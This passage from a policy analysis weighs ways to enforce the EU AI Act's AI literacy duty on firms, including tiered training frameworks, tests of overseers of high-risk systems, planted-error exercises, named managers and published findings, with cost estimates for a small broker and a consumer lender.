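The European Parliament wanted to keep an obligation on firms. It also asked the Commission and member states to promote literacy in the wider population and help small firms, for example through public-private partnerships. The final law takes the same approach but does not mention partnerships. Going back to encouragement alone would require another amendment, and it would not help with any of the three tests because firms would have no duty to breach.

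### Using the soft duty in larger cases

The Irish commissioner described a lack of AI literacy as a possible aggravating factor, in effect proposing to leave Article 4 unchanged and use it when something else goes wrong. Similarly, the Bundesnetzagentur's view that missing literacy can breach a duty of care would let it count against a firm in a civil claim. Neither approach needs a new law, and a small firm pays nothing extra unless it faces a case.

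This works best where the authority has already proved another breach, such as an unlabelled deepfake, and does not have to decide how much literacy is enough. It could miss the insurance broker, who may never face a larger case. There is also the danger Krawiec described, that firms will buy a programme as cheap protection against fines.

Authorities could limit that danger by announcing that they will give credit only for measures that dealt with the failure in question. The deepfake company would then get no credit for a general video about AI, but it might get some for a half-hour session on labelling. The broker problem has no similar solution. Firms without high-risk systems usually do less harm, but their clients can still be harmed, as the one with the flooded cellar was.

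### Filling in the content

The AI Board must adopt recommendations on literacy, but the European Parliament and Council set no deadline. The Board has discussed the subject since at least December 2024, when Austria and Norway gave presentations, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024).

The Board has apparently not yet adopted the recommendations on literacy. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission told the Board that they were being developed, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). Member states described their national work on literacy at the next meeting, on 18 November, but the Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions no adopted text. In early December the Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board covered medical devices, codes of practice and technical standards,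 but not literacy. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027. Unless it adopts something before then, firms will have been under the amended duty for more than seven months without the common objectives.

The most developed proposal for what such a text could contain is the framework that Lucia Velasco, Siddhi Pal and Catherine Schneider wrote for Interface in August 2026. It sorts people into three tiers by how they use AI and how serious the consequences are, rather than by job title or seniority. People in the top tier also need everything in the two below.

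| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should know | Evidence the firm keeps | At the consumer lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, baseline | Everyone working for the organisation, including contractors | Which AI systems it uses, general risks such as invented facts, and whom to tell | A record of awareness training or something equivalent | All 200 employees |
| L1, operational | People whose job requires an AI system | The system's limits, how to check its output, and when to ask for help | Training records for that system, with written reasons linking the training to roles and risks | Clerks who draft letters with the chatbot every day |
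| L2, oversight | People who operate or oversee a high-risk system | How to recognise malfunction and bias, and when to override | A documented assessment of competence, renewed at least yearly or when the system changes | The ten credit officers |

A firm would list its AI systems and their users, assign each person to a tier, train them for it, record what it did and why, and review the result when systems or roles change. Interface draws the content mainly from existing material, including the 21 competences in DigComp and a British government benchmark for AI skills at work.

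The framework would make the lender's two files much easier to judge. The thin file, with its ten-minute video, might meet L0. It lacks the reasons required for L1 and the assessment required for L2, and an inspector could see this without knowing anything about credit scoring. The reasoned file would meet L0 and L1, and would lack only the formal assessment of the ten officers required for L2.

The boundary between L0 and L1 looks easy to exploit. Interface puts chatbot users in L1 if the tool is integral to their job and in L0 if their use is incidental, so a manager could save money by calling everyone's use incidental. The Board could fix this with a crude threshold, such as weekly use, which an inspector could check against the chatbot's usage records.

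A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether the recommended training works. In one version of the brief, Interface wrote that there was no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for. The French school workshop is only a partial counterexample, since it taught teenagers and tested them two days later. A European benchmark could therefore commit firms everywhere to an ineffective course. Inspectors could also come to treat it as a rule without admitting it, as happened with some guidance under the British Principles. The reply is that a published benchmark is easier to correct than thousands of private guesses, provided firms may depart from it if they give reasons.

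Interface warns against certificates for now because of this uncertainty. It argues that without a validated way to measure learning, a certificate would only give untested courses "the look of rigour". It wants governments to work with industry, training providers and researchers to commission such a measure first.

The EU is moving faster with schoolchildren. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reports that the EU has started work on an AI literacy certificate for successful 15-year-olds, planned for the next school year. That doesn't quite contradict Interface's advice, since schools already have an official literacy framework and researchers built many of the existing tests for students. But employers will eventually receive applications from young people with these certificates, and some may file them as evidence for Article 4, even though a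 certificate earned at 15 wouldn't show that an employee understands a scoring tool.

Training bodies have an interest in keeping the duty. AI Campus welcomed the amended article, but it offers its courses for free, so it would gain less from a market for certificates than commercial providers would.

Small firms could save money under this option, because they would no longer have to work out for themselves what to teach. If a broker spends four hours on the list and the reasons and then trains its eight clerks in a one-hour session, the 12 hours of staff time cost €420 at €35 an hour. Making the tiers compulsory would need an amendment to the Act, but recommendations, a benchmark or the voluntary codes of conduct that the Act already provides for need no new legislation.

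### Concentrating on the people who oversee high-risk systems

The law is already moving towards this option, since Article 26(2) will require competent overseers and a breach will carry an EU fine. In its 2025 answers, the European Commission likewise suggested that high-risk systems might need additional measures. Coglianese and Crum's test, which would reserve close supervision for uses that could do serious harm, also supports this option.

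Its main advantage is that supervisors would have far fewer firms to visit. On the earlier estimate of 40 five-day reviews a year, the Dutch AFM could visit all 145 lenders it licenses in about three and a half years, while visiting all its licence holders that use AI would take about 33 years. A visit would also be more likely to end in a finding, because the inspector could question the officers.

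Timing is a serious weakness, because the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest and will not cover many older systems. Critics disagree about whether the Act demands too little or too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers its demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Digital Omnibus postponed them without fixing the problem. On that view, adding an examination for overseers would make the regime worse.

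Supporters of testing can answer that the delay is useful, because nobody has yet set a standard for judging overseers and the Commission already has to write guidelines on Article 26. Those guidelines could recommend that each overseer review a mix of good and bad cases before starting work, and explain which results should worry the firm. A bank would probably prefer such a test to a dispute with an inspector over what "necessary" means.

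This would cost nothing to a florist or a broker who uses only a chatbot, but a lender with two credit officers would pay more per person than a bank with two hundred. Issuing guidelines would not require a new law, but making an examination compulsory or bringing older systems into scope would.

The clerk's letter about flood cover would remain where it is now, under Article 4 alone.

### Asking firms for evidence of performance

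Testing people with planted errors shows whether they notice a problem and act on it, which training records can't. But this option has few organised supporters. Interface makes a more limited proposal, that firms use proportionate assessments to find out whether understanding has improved. Peh and colleagues are developing tests of what people contribute when they are allowed to use AI, though not as a legal requirement. The nearest legal model is the American rule that chemical plants must verify what workers understood from their training.

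Cost is a problem for small firms because most of the work is preparation. The lender's round of planted errors costs about €2,450, or €12 per employee. If the broker also spends 20 hours preparing the letters and its eight clerks each spend 15 minutes on the exercise, its round costs €770, or €96 per clerk.

An authority or trade association could solve this by preparing the letters once and sending them to every broker. Each broker would then pay about €70 for the clerks' time. A shared set would also stop firms from choosing errors that anybody would spot, but it would have to change often enough that staff couldn't pass the answers around.

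The law is a harder obstacle, because under the amended Article 4 an authority couldn't penalise the broker for three clerks missing a wrong date. A new provision could instead require firms to run an exercise and respond to the results, as the Consumer Duty requires British firms to act on what they find in their data. A breach would then be easy to recognise, because the authority could check whether the broker had done anything about the wrong dates.

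Employees may object that their manager will use the results of an exercise like this against them. The European Trade Union Confederation has called for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work, and a literacy duty that produced individual scores would give unions another reason to ask for one. In Germany, elected works councils represent employees and have a say in how employers run in-house training. A firm could meet much of the objection by reporting results by department, without names. This would not work for people who oversee high-risk systems, because each of them must be competent.

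Authorities could start by inviting firms to take part in a yearly anonymous exercise, which would require no new power. The volunteers would probably be better than average, but researchers could follow the results over time. Those results would be the closest equivalent to the salmonella samples that showed American officials whether food was getting safer.

### A responsible manager, or published findings

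Britain's senior managers regime makes a named person answerable for each area of a financial firm. The EU has taken a step in this direction for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice asks them to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also asks them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Naming people does not by itself make a rule clear, though. The allocation of responsibilities was the part of this commitment that most needed clarification, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist.

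For AI literacy, the simplest version would require each firm to name one manager who can explain its measures. An inspector would then not have to interview several managers to find out who decided that fifteen years in lending was enough preparation for a scoring tool. At the broker's office, this person would be the owner, and naming her would cost nothing. An authority can already ask who made such a decision, but the Bundesnetzagentur advises that Article 4 does not require an AI officer, so compelling firms to name someone would need legislation.

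Personal fines would go much further and seem premature. The British regulator has to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, which is difficult if nobody has settled what steps are reasonable. A firm might also appoint a junior literacy officer to take the blame. The usual remedy is to require that the officer be a director.

The AFM wants the power to publish, which the Dutch bill would deny it. The best argument for publishing is that other firms can learn from each case.

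The fear of bad publicity is a weaker argument. In the earlier model of the lender's choice, with a review every 66 years, the full programme would be cheaper than the video only if the fine and the lost business together exceeded about €290,000. With a review every three and a half years, the threshold would be about €15,400. Publicity would therefore matter much more to banks that expect regular visits than to brokers.

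It would also be unfair to damage a firm's reputation over a standard it could not have known. Authorities could describe early cases without naming the firm, and other firms would still learn most of the lesson. Authorities probably need no new power to publish an anonymous summary, but they would usually need one in national law to name the firm.

### How the options compare

The costs in the table are for the broker with eight clerks unless it mentions another firm.

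| Option | Who supports it | Which test it improves | Cost to a small firm | New legislation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouragement and public training only | The Commission in 2025, telecoms associations | None | None beyond staff time | Yes, to repeal the duty |
| Soft duty as evidence in larger cases | An Irish commissioner; the German regulator, for civil claims | Recognising a breach and making it matter, but only where there is a larger case | None until a case arises | No |
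| Board recommendations, benchmark or tiers | Interface; the legislators, for the recommendations | Recognising a breach | About €420 in the first year | No, unless the tiers become binding |
| Tested overseers of high-risk systems | Existing law, in part; Interface, for its top tier | All three, for high-risk systems only | None for the broker; high per person for a small lender | No for guidelines, yes for a compulsory examination |
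| Evidence of performance | Interface, in part; some test researchers | Recognising a breach | €70 to €770 a round | Yes to compel firms, no for volunteers |
| Named manager | British financial law offers the model | Finding a breach, slightly | Almost none | Yes |
| Published findings | The AFM | Recognising a breach; the consequence, for firms that expect visits | None, unless the authority names the firm | Usually for named firms, probably not for anonymous summaries |

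Several of these options depend on one another. The authority could judge larger cases more easily if it could compare the firm's training with a published tier, and a test for overseers would benefit from data that volunteers had already produced.

Only the focus on high-risk systems would make violations much more likely to be discovered, and it would do so by leaving out most firms. A violation at the broker would still most likely be discovered through an employee who reports that nobody trained her. An authority could make such reports more useful at almost no cost by publishing a short list of what employees should be told, so that they know when they have something to report.
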